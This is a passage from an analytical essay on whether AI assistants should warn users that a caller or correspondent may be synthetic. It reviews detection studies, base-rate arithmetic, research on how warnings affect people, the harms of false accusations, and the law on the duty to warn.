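One sceptical journalist is a small obstacle, and he would want to check her story anyway. The problem grows if most phones use similar detectors, because a caller who needs to disguise her voice would then meet the same suspicion wherever she called. A personhood credential could let her prove that she is human without giving her name, but only if she had one and the journalist accepted it. The warning also stops being private if the phone passes it to a bank, an employer or a platform that can act against her. Lamo and Calo's argument then applies much more strongly, since she may have to identify herself to an organisation to clear her name.

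Anonymity deserves less protection when the other party wants something. If a stranger asks a user for $8,000, he can't reasonably object to her wanting to know who he is, and a warning that prompts her to ask doesn't wrong him. The nurse, by contrast, asks only to be heard. A phone that based its warnings on the request instead of the voice would be less likely to expose the nurse, but it would have to listen to everything she said.

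## How often a warning would be right

The journalist's phone correctly flagged the nurse's voice, but if it had also flagged his last twenty human callers, he would have had little reason to believe it. How often a warning is right depends on the base rate, which is the share of calls that are synthetic, as well as on the detector. When few calls are synthetic, a detector that does very well in a laboratory can be wrong about most of the calls it flags in ordinary use.

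Most published tests come from laboratories. They use short clips or chats, often about half of them synthetic, and participants usually know they are looking for AI.

### People judging text

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), people chatted for five minutes with a human and an AI system at the same time, then tried to pick the human. When GPT-4.5 played a humanlike persona, people picked it instead of the real human 73% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, only 23% of the time, so they weren't just guessing.

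In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected people to be better at telling a human from a model in Finnish, because models have less Finnish to learn from and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the formal language. In May 2026, 36 judges questioned a person and ChatGPT 5.2 in writing, with no time limit. Seventeen judges correctly identified the human, 16 mistook the model for the human, and three were unsure.

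The judges' most common opening strategy, going by language, was also their worst. Those who used it took slang and missing commas as signs of a human, and they were wrong more often than right. Questions about memories and feelings worked better, and questions that exploited known weaknesses of language models may have too. A user who finds typos in a pasted chat therefore has little evidence that a human wrote it, since a bot can easily produce them.

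Knowing the other party helps people spot an imitation less than one might hope. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system that imitated one of the researchers, using ten years of that person's messages. Twenty friends and colleagues chatted with both the system and the researcher, and 13 correctly picked the researcher, a result that guessing could easily produce (p = 0.26). With only 20 rounds, the study could have missed a real ability to tell them apart. It also discouraged questions such as "What did I give you for your birthday?", which a suspicious friend could normally ask.

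*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that such short tests are a very easy version of Turing's challenge, and that unrestricted conversation would expose more of a machine's weaknesses. That may be true when people are looking for weaknesses, but the volunteers who spent a week messaging the bot in the study by Gressel and colleagues had no reason to test it.

### People judging voices and videos

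Listeners do somewhat better than readers. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* describes a large experiment in which listeners spotted deepfakes in English and Mandarin about 73% of the time. Hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. According to *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), many studies found that people's accuracy with cloned voices was between 60% and 80%.

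These figures mostly come from isolated clips. *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used recorded conversations, typically 20 to 60 seconds long, between two people or between a person and one of nine AI voice systems. The 397 listeners recognised the AI systems 84% of the time, but they also mistook about 30% of the human speakers for machines. The systems were 2025 models with stiff intonation and excessive politeness, so newer ones may be harder to spot.

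*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) reports the most alarming result, but the study was very small. Its 22 participants listened to 16 short clips of scam calls and identified which were AI with an average accuracy of 37.5%, worse than tossing a coin. Most listeners labelled five of the eight human clips as AI. However, just two people recorded all eight human clips, reading from scripts with the "uh"s and "um"s written in, so the result may partly reflect how unnatural they sounded.

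People also struggle with silent video. In *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), participants correctly identified 76.0% of real five-second clips of people speaking, but only 52.6% of clips made with recent video generators. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), another video study, participants missed 108 of 390 deepfakes and called 82 of 390 real videos fake. They were about equally confident whether the video was real or fake, so a user's certainty doesn't help much in telling the two apart.

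### Noticing an AI on a video call

A live video call gives people more clues about whether the other party is synthetic. For *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) recruited 200 people for calls of at least ten minutes without telling them that they would be talking to an AI agent. The agent had a synthetic face and voice and was instructed to pose as a human, for example as a hiring manager or a party planner. Afterwards, 80.5% of the participants said they had realised within ten seconds that they were talking to an AI, another 13% said it had taken them ten to thirty seconds, and only 1% said they had never realised.

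Participants most often mentioned unnatural movement, tone of voice and facial expressions. The agents also took an average of 3.8 seconds to reply, whereas people talking face to face take about a quarter of a second.

However, the researchers asked participants how long they had taken to recognize the AI only after revealing that it was one. Some may have remembered a vague sense of oddness as a firm conclusion, as Gressel and colleagues suspected their own volunteers had. No participant talked to a human, so the study can't show how often they would have mistaken a real person with a poor connection for an AI. It also doesn't cover human fraudsters with swapped faces, who can reply without the agents' long delays.

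Barrington and colleagues also ran existing detectors on the recordings. They reported each detector's equal error rate, which is its error rate when it is set to miss synthetic parties as often as it wrongly flags humans. The best text detector had a rate of 8% on agents from one supplier but 23% on agents from another. The best audio detector had a rate of 23%, and the best video detector 33%. The text detector presumably used the agent's whole side of the call, which averaged almost 1,000 words. An assistant wouldn't have that much text in the first minute.

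An equal error rate can also overstate a detector's accuracy, because researchers choose the best cut-off after seeing the correct answers. At its default cut-off, the best audio detector was right only 60% of the time with one supplier's agents and 49% with the other's. It could partly separate humans from agents, but its default cut-off was wrong for these calls.

### Voice detectors in the studio and on the phone

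On clean recordings, the best voice detectors now far outperform people. Podonos, a company that evaluates voice AI, tests them on 4,524 English clips, half of them real, averaging under five seconds. It keeps the answers secret because vendors routinely report about 99% accuracy on their own test sets, according to its *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) reproduces the results of 29 October 2026, in which 13 of the 28 systems exceeded 95% accuracy, compared with two of eight in May.

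The commercial systems still differed enormously in how often they flagged real people:

| System | Real clips flagged as synthetic | Synthetic clips missed |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend (ARCAS 290M) | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Hiya | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Pindrop | 6.2% | 3.7% |
| Hive | 2.4% | 30.5% |
| Reality Defender | 53.7% | 3.6% |

Hiya and Reality Defender declined some of the clips, and their rates cover only those they accepted. Selvarajan and colleagues work for Neural Defend, which ranked first, although Podonos did the scoring. Under the current rules, vendors see their results before deciding whether to publish them, so some poor results may be missing. The real clips come from public collections that some detectors may have been trained on. A false positive rate of 0.1% is therefore probably a best case.

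Phone lines make detection harder because they compress speech, which discards some of the sound. In *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), a detector's error rate on recordings gathered outside the laboratory rose from about 8% to 25% under heavy compression. *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) found that several other detectors also got worse as compression increased. Some training methods may cause a detector to treat traces of compression as a sign of AI and so flag real people on bad lines. Podonos prepared versions of its clips that imitate phone calls but had not published results for them by the end of October.

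Li and colleagues trained a model specifically to tell humans from machines, and it misclassified only one of 64 recorded telephone conversations between people. This is encouraging, but with so small a sample, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 8%. The telephone recordings also included no synthetic voices, so they can't be used to measure how often the model misses one.

Companies that check live conversations reveal less about their error rates. LG Uplus claims 95% accuracy for ixi-O but gives no false positive rate. The University of Maryland's *OmniSpeech Launches Real-Time Voice Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes an app for Zoom that shows green for a likely human, red for a deepfake and yellow when it is uncertain. The yellow result is sensible, but the announcement gives no error rate for any colour.

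Tests on deepfakes that have circulated suggest that laboratory figures are too optimistic. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a test on deepfakes shared on social media in 2024, in which no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. In *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), which used political deepfakes, the commercial tool Incode reached 91% with a false positive rate of 2.6%. Neither test used live calls. Deliberate attempts to avoid detection lower accuracy further, and fraudsters have more reason to try this than the people who prepare test clips.

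### AI models judging transcripts

A user who pastes a chat into an assistant usually gets the opinion of a general language model, which wasn't built as a detector. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested the accuracy of such opinions by giving AI models 557 pairs of transcripts from Turing tests, one with a human and one with a chatbot, and asking which was which. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time and GPT-5.5 76%, while the people who had held the original conversations were right 55% of the time. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns typical of language models, reached 89%.

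The general models were much better at identifying chatbots that had no persona. Claude Opus 4.6 identified 96% of these, but only 59% of those that played an introverted college student. GPT-5.5 fell from 93% to 58%. GPTZero's accuracy did not fall in this way, although it did badly on ELIZA, which the two general models always recognised. A fraudster's bot will have a persona, so the lower figures are more relevant for an assistant.

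Working with pairs also makes the task easier, because exactly one of the two is a chatbot. When GPTZero judged single conversations, its accuracy fell to 77%. An assistant given a pasted chat also has only one conversation to judge, and the people in that chat probably weren't trying to expose a bot, as many of the people in these transcripts were. The chatbots in the test were older than the best judges, which may have learned what such chatbots sound like.

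General models did worse with sound. When Li and colleagues asked nine of them to judge the recorded conversations, the models averaged 45% accuracy. GPT-4o labeled almost everything human, so it rarely mistook a real person for a machine but missed most of the machines. SeaLLMs-Audio erred the other way, labeling 89% of the human conversations as synthetic. The purpose-built model was 96% accurate. An assistant that can hold a spoken conversation may therefore be unable to tell whether someone else's voice is real.

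### Who gets flagged by mistake

A detector's false positives can fall mostly on certain people, which an average rate doesn't show. In the best-known example, Liang and colleagues tested seven AI-text detectors in 2023 on essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of those essays but almost none by American eighth-graders. One detector flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025).

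The likely reason was that the detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people with a smaller vocabulary write more predictably. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them, so a student could avoid a false accusation by having AI revise the essay.

Detectors have changed since then, but the problem remains. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) collected 135,389 academic documents by non-native writers, each with a version edited by a native speaker. They ran 13 freely available detectors on the documents written before ChatGPT, which were almost certainly written by humans. False positive rates ranged from 0% to 100% on the same texts. Human editing raised one detector's rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%, although the writers and content were the same.

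This study has no papers by native speakers for comparison, so it can't show how large the bias is now. It does show that an honest writer's chance of being flagged depends heavily on the detector. A low false positive rate isn't enough to recommend a detector, either. Binoculars had the best record on unedited papers, but it did no better than guessing on the video agents' transcripts in the study by Barrington and colleagues.

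Other groups may also be wrongly flagged more often. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran a detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. The difference is small, and the detector dates from 2019. The detector also flagged shorter posts more often, which matters because chat messages are often short.

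Voice detectors are also biased. *Towards Trustworthy Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reviews studies in which detectors had higher false positive rates for men than for women, and their accuracy varied with accent and language. If a detector mistakes someone for synthetic because of their accent or writing style, it will probably make the same mistake the next time they call or write.

### The base-rate calculation

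Nobody has measured the base rate for ordinary calls, so the numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose a phone company checks 1,000,000 calls and 1 in 1,000 has a synthetic caller. Its detector catches 95% of synthetic callers and wrongly flags 5% of humans. It therefore flags 950 of the 1,000 synthetic callers and 49,950 of the 999,000 humans. Only 950 of the 50,900 warnings are correct, so the positive predictive value is 1.9%.

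In general, if b is the base rate, h the share of synthetic callers that the detector catches, and f its false positive rate, then

positive predictive value = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

Changing f or b makes a large difference:

| Illustrative case | Base rate | False positive rate | Correct warnings | False warnings | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All calls | 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
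| All calls, better detector | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| Already suspicious calls | 1 in 5 | 5% | 190,000 | 40,000 | 83% |

Each row covers 1,000,000 calls and a detector that catches 95% of synthetic callers. In the first row, catching all of them would raise the share of correct warnings only from 1.9% to 2.0%. When synthetic callers are rare, nearly all the improvement has to come from flagging fewer humans.

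In the first case, a user who received five calls a day would get about 91 false warnings and fewer than two correct ones a year. With the better detector, she would get about two of each.

The third case uses the original detector on a group of calls where synthetic voices are much more common. An assistant might do this by checking only unknown callers who ask for money. Its warnings would be more reliable and most callers would avoid the voice check, but something would first have to detect the request for money.

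The 0.1% in the second case matches Neural Defend's result on studio clips, but it is an error rate per clip, not per call. Five minutes of speech contains 60 five-second clips. If a detector checked each one with an independent 0.1% chance of error, it would wrongly flag about 6% of honest callers at least once. In practice, the errors would probably cluster on the same people, and a designer could require several suspicious clips before showing a warning. But that would delay the warning when the user may be about to pay.

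The share of warnings that protect someone from fraud will be lower still if many synthetic callers are pharmacies or people with speech devices.

### When a warning is worth giving

A warning that is usually wrong can still be worth giving if a correct one prevents a large loss and a false one does little damage. Let p be the probability that the warning is correct, B the benefit of a correct warning and C the cost of a false one, measured in the same units. On average, the warning brings a benefit of pB and a cost of (1 − p)C. It is better than silence when

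pB > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C / (B + C)

Suppose a correct warning does 500 units of good because it may stop a theft. If a pop-up saying "this voice is probably synthetic" does 25 units of harm when it is wrong, it is worth showing only when p is above 25/525, or 4.8%. Advice to call back on a known number might do only 1 unit of harm, by taking up the user's time, so it is worth giving when p is above 1/501, or 0.2%. These values are illustrative too. Realistic ones would have to come from experiments on how people respond to warnings.

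In the first case in the table, p is 1.9% after a flag, which is enough for the advice but not for the pop-up. The phone should tell the user to call back without telling her that the caller is synthetic.

An accusation needs more evidence because a false one does more harm. A man wrongly told to expect a call back from his bank or his sister loses a few minutes. If he is wrongly labeled a fake, he may lose a job interview or a friend's trust. If hanging up on an honest caller loses 500, the same amount a correct decision saves, warnings must be right at least 50% of the time to justify hanging up, and even the detector whose warnings are right 49% of the time falls just short.

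The advice can still be useful when the detector is wrong because, unlike the pop-up, it contains no claim about the voice. This makes it easier to justify than it would seem from the calculation.

For callers who already seem suspicious, the detector's result may not change the advice. If 1 in 5 of these callers is synthetic, the original detector leaves 10,000 synthetic callers and 760,000 humans unflagged, so an unflagged caller has a 1.3% chance of being synthetic, still well above 0.2%. The assistant should recommend calling back whether or not the detector flags the caller.

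### Where the rule is too simple

The rule compares each message with silence, but an assistant can choose between several messages. Suppose users ignore the quiet advice half the time, so its benefit is 250 instead of 500. With the same costs as before, the pop-up is better than the advice only when p exceeds 8.8%. Between 4.8% and 8.8%, the pop-up is better than silence, but the advice is better than both.

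The rule also leaves out the effect of each warning on later ones. A user may not mind one unnecessary suggestion to call back, but she will probably stop reading them if she gets one every day. A false warning can then do harm by leading her to ignore a later, correct one. This is a real danger with a threshold of 0.2%, because a large share of calls from strangers could trigger a warning.

Adding up B and C also hides who benefits and who is harmed. The user gains from a correct warning, while much of the harm from a false one falls on an honest caller. If false warnings repeatedly fall on people with certain accents, an average harm of 25 may be accurate for callers as a whole but far too low for those people. A designer might reasonably refuse to harm one group to protect everyone else, even when the total is positive.

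The benefit also varies with the call, so an assistant shouldn't use 500 for both a caller who wants a bank transfer and a pharmacy calling about a ready prescription. If the warning is meant to prevent theft, p should be the probability of an attempted theft, and the synthetic voice is only one piece of evidence for that.

Finally, the assistant has to estimate p. When a detector displays "95% synthetic", the number is usually a score, which doesn't necessarily mean that 95% of such callers are synthetic. Turning the score into a probability requires a base rate for that kind of call and error rates from similar calls, and companies would have to keep updating both as voices and fraudsters change. The 0.2% threshold for advice tolerates large errors in that estimate. A 50% threshold tolerates much less error, because an assistant that puts p at 60% when it is really 20% will hang up on four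 honest callers for every synthetic one.

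## What a warning does to the user and to the person accused

The last calculation used invented values for the benefit and harm of a warning. Experiments give some idea of realistic values, but most used recorded videos or simulated payments, so no one was trying to persuade the participants in real time.

### Warnings about recorded deepfakes

People can accept that a video is fake and still believe what they heard in it. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments in which participants watched a video of an invented person confessing. In the first two, a local official admitted taking a bribe, and in the third, a vegan influencer admitted eating meat. Some participants first read that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". Afterwards, everyone rated the person's guilt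 from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning impossible to say.

The second experiment had 275 participants. Those who saw the deepfake without a warning gave an average rating of 2.14, and those who were warned gave 0.62. A control group, who couldn't hear the confession over the noise of a slot machine, gave −0.29. The warning therefore removed a little over 60% of the video's effect.

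The rest of the effect came partly from people who believed the warning. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned participants agreed that the video was a deepfake, and 28 of those 52 still judged the official guilty because of what he said in it. But the official was fictional, and participants may have treated his confession as part of the story, as a film audience does when it decides that a character is guilty.

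Clark and Lewandowsky also tested a general warning that deepfakes exist. It didn't make participants more likely to think the video was fake, but it lowered their guilt ratings, both for the deepfake and for a real video of the same confession, where they fell from 2.18 to 1.49. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such warnings because they make people discount real evidence too. General warnings may not help people spot fakes either. Hedrih (2024), in *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings*, describes a British study in which 21.6% of participants picked the one deepfake out of five videos, when guessing would give 20%.

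A larger study found a similar partial effect. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, recruited 1,250 British people for each of two experiments. In the deepfake, a witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run. The warning said that someone had flagged the video as a deepfake and that its content was "likely to be false". The warning accounted for roughly 13% of the variation in guilt scores in the first experiment and 6% in the second. In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the witness had convictions for fraud. Even together, the warning and the information about the convictions removed only about half of the video's effect.

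Feelings may be harder to correct than beliefs. PsyPost reports a study in which fact-checks made people less likely to believe deepfakes of politicians but didn't repair the politicians' reputations, although the bad feelings had largely faded by the end of the week. If these results carry over to phone calls, a mother who hears her daughter's cloned voice crying could accept that the voice is probably synthetic and still be frightened enough to pay before the fear fades.

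### Warnings at the point of payment

The best field evidence comes from Alipay, a Chinese payment service. *Mental States* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports a two-month test there of two new warnings on payments that looked risky. Victims of the frauds these warnings target are often chatting with the fraudster in another app while they pay, so the setting is close to a live conversation.

About 4 million users saw the existing warning, headed "Beware of Fraud". Another 43,015 saw a blunter one, which called the payment "highly likely to be deceptive". A third group of 153,470 read "You may be scammed", with examples of common tricks and advice to verify the order first. Fraud followed 0.24% of the existing warnings, 0.13% of the blunt ones and 0.17% of those with advice. These are reductions of 46% and 29%. (The paper gives larger improvements, which don't match its own rates.)

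The new, blunt warnings also put people off safe payments. Users went ahead with a safe payment after 94.6% of the old warnings and 90.4% of the blunt ones. For every 1,000 warnings, the blunt wording prevented about one more fraud and interrupted about 42 more safe payments. Everyone in the test saw some warning, so the test can't show how much better a warning is than none.

Wen and colleagues also interviewed 17 fraud victims, nine of whom had seen a warning as they paid. Some took it for a routine message or a bug, and two asked the fraudster about it. A user who gets an alert during a call can also ask the caller about it, and the caller will have an answer ready.

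In a simulation, buttons prevented more fraudulent payments than text did. Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023), in *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era*, asked British adults to handle three payment requests in a mock banking app, one of them fraudulent. Of the 8,958 people who finished, 22% of those using a typical app paid the fraudster. Adding messages about how much they stood to lose cut that share to 18%, while adding prominent buttons to cancel, postpone or call the bank cut it by 12 percentage points. When the app had these buttons and showed warnings mainly for suspicious payments, 4% paid the fraudster.

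This last version also reduced the share of legitimate payments that people completed, from 57% to 50%. This drop probably overstates the problem, because the participants knew that some requests might be fraudulent. They also worked from written descriptions and screenshots, without a fraudster urging them to hurry.

### Warnings during a phone call

Sharevski, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings*, tested spoken warnings on people's own phones. They invited 36 legally blind and 36 sighted Americans to an interview about unsolicited communication. The day before the interview, they called each participant with a recorded scam. The recording either offered a lower interest rate or threatened legal action over a Social Security number, and told the listener to press one. A third of the participants got no warning. The rest got either a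 short warning that the call was likely a scam or a longer one that added a reason, for example that banks never rush customers into changing an account.

Only two people pressed 1, and both had heard the longer warning. One had trouble with a screen reader, and the other wanted to waste the scammer's time. Nobody in the group without a warning pressed 1, so despite its title, the study can't show that warnings made people less likely to comply. Many participants never picked up. The interviews are more informative. Some participants who answered the call said they hung up because the warning told them to. In a pilot, participants had rejected a warning that asked them to press a key, because they might mistake it for part of the scam. A voice assistant that interrupts a call could cause the same confusion.

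The scam was also a recording, so the caller couldn't argue with the warning. Research on detecting live scams often concentrates on the detector, and *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment* left the design of user notifications to later work. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) describes an unusual warning for a simulated scam call. The screen shows a police logo, the words "This is a scam call", and a sentence that the caller is likely to say next. If he then says it, the user has evidence that she can judge for herself. However, participants saw only predictions that the researchers considered accurate, so the experiment didn't test how people react to a wrong one.

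### Fatigue and false reassurance

People may stop taking in warnings they see too often. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), a literature review, suggests that customers may tap through payment warnings out of habit, as people do with other repeated messages. It recommends showing fewer warnings and saving them for risky payments.

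The mock banking app provides some evidence of fatigue. The messages about losses had no significant effect when the fraudulent request came third, after two legitimate ones. The buttons still worked, and with buttons and targeted warnings, 5% of people paid the fraudster when the fraud came first and 1% when it came third. But fatigue may not be the whole explanation, because people using the typical app also improved with practice. The share of them who paid the fraudster fell from 27% to 18%, which left fewer fraudulent payments for the messages to prevent. Three payments in about twenty minutes are also a poor test of how people respond to months of alerts.

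A user who relies on warnings may take silence to mean that the caller is genuine. Spearing and colleagues cite research on this "implied truth effect", in which labels on some misleading content lead people to assume that unlabelled content is accurate. They also cite studies in which warnings made people distrust everything. Their study couldn't test which reaction is more common because participants saw only one video, and either reaction might be different on the phone.

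A user who gets no alert may wrongly assume that the call is safe. In the earlier example, where one caller in 1,000 was synthetic, about 949,000 calls went unflagged and 50 of those were synthetic, or roughly one in 19,000. A user who heard no alert could fairly conclude that the voice was human, but the detector isn't designed to catch a human fraudster using his own voice. An app that shows green for a likely human, as OmniSpeech's does on Zoom, makes it easier to assume that the call is safe.

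### How people treat someone they suspect

People tend to think less of someone they suspect of using AI. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein et al., 2023), pairs of people chatted in an app that suggested replies. Participants saw partners who used the suggestions as closer and more cooperative, but they gave worse ratings to partners they suspected of using them.

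Researchers call this loss of trust the "replicant effect". According to *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024), studies have found it in chats, online dating and email. In the email study, recipients trusted a sender less after someone told them that AI had been involved in the writing. An assistant that flags a message would be doing much the same thing. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) suggests that trust falls because people treat a message labelled as AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. For example, an apology reveals less about the sender if a program may have chosen the words.

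Some people react much more warmly. In interviews for *From Content to Strategy* (2026), a few participants called it insincere to use AI when communicating with someone close, although all of them had done so. Most saw it as a sign of effort. One said she almost cried when she found out her mother had asked an AI how to talk to her. But she already knew her mother loved her, and a stranger whose message gets flagged can't count on the same generosity.

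### Humans taken for bots

In *Are you an AI?*, Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to analyse 75,777 live WhatsApp conversations between clients and human counsellors at a crisis helpline in India. Clients suspected the counsellor of being AI in 1,157 of these conversations (1.5%), and the share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025.

Clients often became suspicious after a counsellor didn't answer a question, repeated stock phrases or replied slowly. A tired human counsellor with several chats open may do all three. Some clients may instead have been reacting to the automated messages that opened many conversations.

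In 84% of these cases the counsellor reassured the client. About 55% of the reassured clients became less suspicious, and another 28% dropped the subject. When counsellors steered the conversation back to the client's problem instead, 52% of clients kept pressing, became frustrated or left. The counsellors chose how to respond, so some of this difference may be due to the clients rather than the response.

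No assistant told these clients that the counsellor was probably an AI. Such a warning would have made "I assure you, I'm human" harder to believe, since a bot with a human persona would say the same. A false warning could therefore drive someone away from a crisis line when they most need to talk to a person.

Call-centre workers face similar accusations and get less sympathy. Slashdot's *Call Center Workers Are Tired of Being Mistaken for AI* quotes a 2025 Bloomberg report about Jessica Lindsey, an agent for the outsourcing company Concentrix. Customers ask whether she is an AI, or shout "Speak to a representative!" at her. Many have just struggled through an automated menu when she starts reading from a script approved by American Express. Landymore's *Angry Callers Accusing Real Customer Support Staff of Being AI* includes the quotation "They just end up yelling at me and hanging up."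 If a detector also mistook scripted speech for synthetic speech, each of those customers would have an alert to back up the accusation.

### Meta's "Made with AI" label

Meta's "Made with AI" label caused trouble for photographers in 2024. Meta applied it to Facebook and Instagram images that carried industry-standard signals of AI use, and photographers found that trivial edits could trigger it. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* describes tests in which changing a "tiny speck" with Photoshop's generative fill was enough. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, complained that one of his photos was labeled, according to The Jerusalem Post. Social Media Today reports that some artists and photographers had to defend their work against accusations in the comments.

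In July 2024, Meta changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI info", which people could click for details. Meta conceded in a statement that the labels "weren't always aligned with people's expectations", according to PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024). PetaPixel thought the new label would still seem to punish photographers who used Photoshop more than people who used full generative AI.

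Many of the original labels were technically correct, because the photographer had used an AI tool, but "Made with AI" implied that the whole picture was artificial. The synthetic-voice alert on the dentist's phone was misleading in the same way. Vaguer wording such as "AI info" makes the accusation milder but less useful, since it could apply equally to a retouched photograph and an invented one. The photographers could at least see the label and complain, unlike a caller who never learns of an alert.

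### The liar's dividend

Once people know that videos can be faked, someone caught on a real one can dismiss it as a deepfake. Researchers call this the liar's dividend. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* adds that people may come to trust all online video less.

Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments give some idea of how much a false label would help a liar. They told some participants that a real video was a deepfake. In the second experiment, these participants gave an average guilt rating of 1.29, compared with 2.18 among people who saw the same video without a warning. The misinformed participants were also more inclined to think the video was fake than people who had read the general warning. In the third experiment, the false label made no significant difference to judgements of guilt or of whether the video was fake. The label appeared to come from a social media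 platform, and people would presumably be slower to believe the same claim from the accused.

An assistant's false positive could give the accused the independent support he otherwise lacks for denying his own words. Suppose the man who presses his mother to sign over her house does it by phone, and she records the call. If her phone wrongly flagged his voice as synthetic, he could cite the alert as evidence that the recording is fake.

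Even a correct alert could help a fraudster. He might tell his victim that criminals will soon ring her with an AI voice, pretending to be her bank. If her real bank then uses an automated caller to query her payment to him, a synthetic-voice alert will seem to prove him right. This example is hypothetical, but the fraudster would need no technical skill.

### Three wordings compared

None of these experiments compared the three wordings below on a live call, so the table rests on reasoning and not on measurement.

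| Wording | What it asserts | Cost if the suspicion is wrong | What the user can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This is an AI" | That no human is speaking, as a fact | A real person faces an accusation that is hard to disprove, and the user may stop trusting the assistant | Hang up, or ask the caller, who may lie |
| "This voice may be synthetic" | A possibility, and only about the sound | An honest caller faces a milder suspicion that may never go away | Very little, unless the assistant adds advice |
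| "Check by calling back on a number you already have" | Nothing about the caller | Some delay and awkwardness, and perhaps an abandoned conversation | Find out whether the call is from the person it claims to be |

The Alipay test doesn't establish that the first wording is better. Its bluntest warning had the lowest fraud rate, but that warning was about fraud, and the three messages differed in too many ways to show which words mattered. A human fraudster with a cloned voice could also disprove "This is an AI" as easily as "this is a bot" in the dating example.

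When the evidence is weak, "This voice may be synthetic" is more accurate than a definite warning. Cautious wording can still change people's judgements, as the "likely to be false" warning did in Spearing and colleagues' study. But on its own it leaves the user suspicious, with no way to find out whether the voice is real. If it appears on many calls, it may work like Clark and Lewandowsky's general warning and make the user doubt honest callers too.

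Advice to call back resembles the buttons in the mock banking app, which prevented much more fraud than text about losses did. Calling back also gives the user an answer that doesn't depend on what the caller says. But the earlier calculation put the harm of unnecessary advice at only 1 unit, which may be too low, given that people abandoned legitimate payments. On a live call, the user would also have to interrupt someone who insists there is no time.

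An assistant can give an honest reason for its advice, such as "I can't tell whether this is really your daughter", which explains the interruption without accusing anyone. When the user has no independent number to call, as with the engineer from the dating app, the assistant could suggest waiting instead, an option the mock banking app offered with its postpone button.

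## What assistants and platforms owe to the people involved

Advising the woman on the dating app to wait affects other people too. If the engineer is honest, he may lose her trust. If he isn't, the photographs he sent may show another man, who doesn't know that a fraudster is using his face. Her children may also have an interest in her savings. An assistant's actions therefore matter to the user, the other party and outsiders, and their interests can conflict. For example, helping the man in the photographs could mean telling him things the woman said in private.

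In law, a duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming particular people. No court appears to have decided whether an assistant's maker owes users this duty when the assistant detects a likely deepfake and doesn't tell them. Most of the relevant cases predate AI assistants and apply only by analogy.

### No general duty to warn

In the United States, England and other common-law countries, people usually have no duty to rescue or warn a stranger in danger. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of American case law, gives the example of someone who sees a blind man about to step in front of a car and could stop him with a word. The onlooker isn't liable if he keeps quiet.

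The UK Supreme Court took a similar view of banks in *Philipp v Barclays* (2023). Fraudsters had persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband to send £700,000 to the United Arab Emirates. She argued that the bank should have held back the payments because it had reason to suspect fraud. The court held that a bank must normally carry out a customer's clear instructions, but it let her pursue a claim that Barclays had been too slow to try to recover the money. Britain has since required banks to reimburse many such victims, though that duty came from regulation, not the common law.

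An assistant that notices a cloned voice and says nothing starts from the same position, since someone else created the danger. A user who sued would have to show that an exception applies.

### Special relationships

The best-known exception comes from California. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a woman the psychologist could easily have identified. The campus police detained him briefly and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her parents, and two months later he killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes, or should conclude, that a patient is seriously dangerous to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person.

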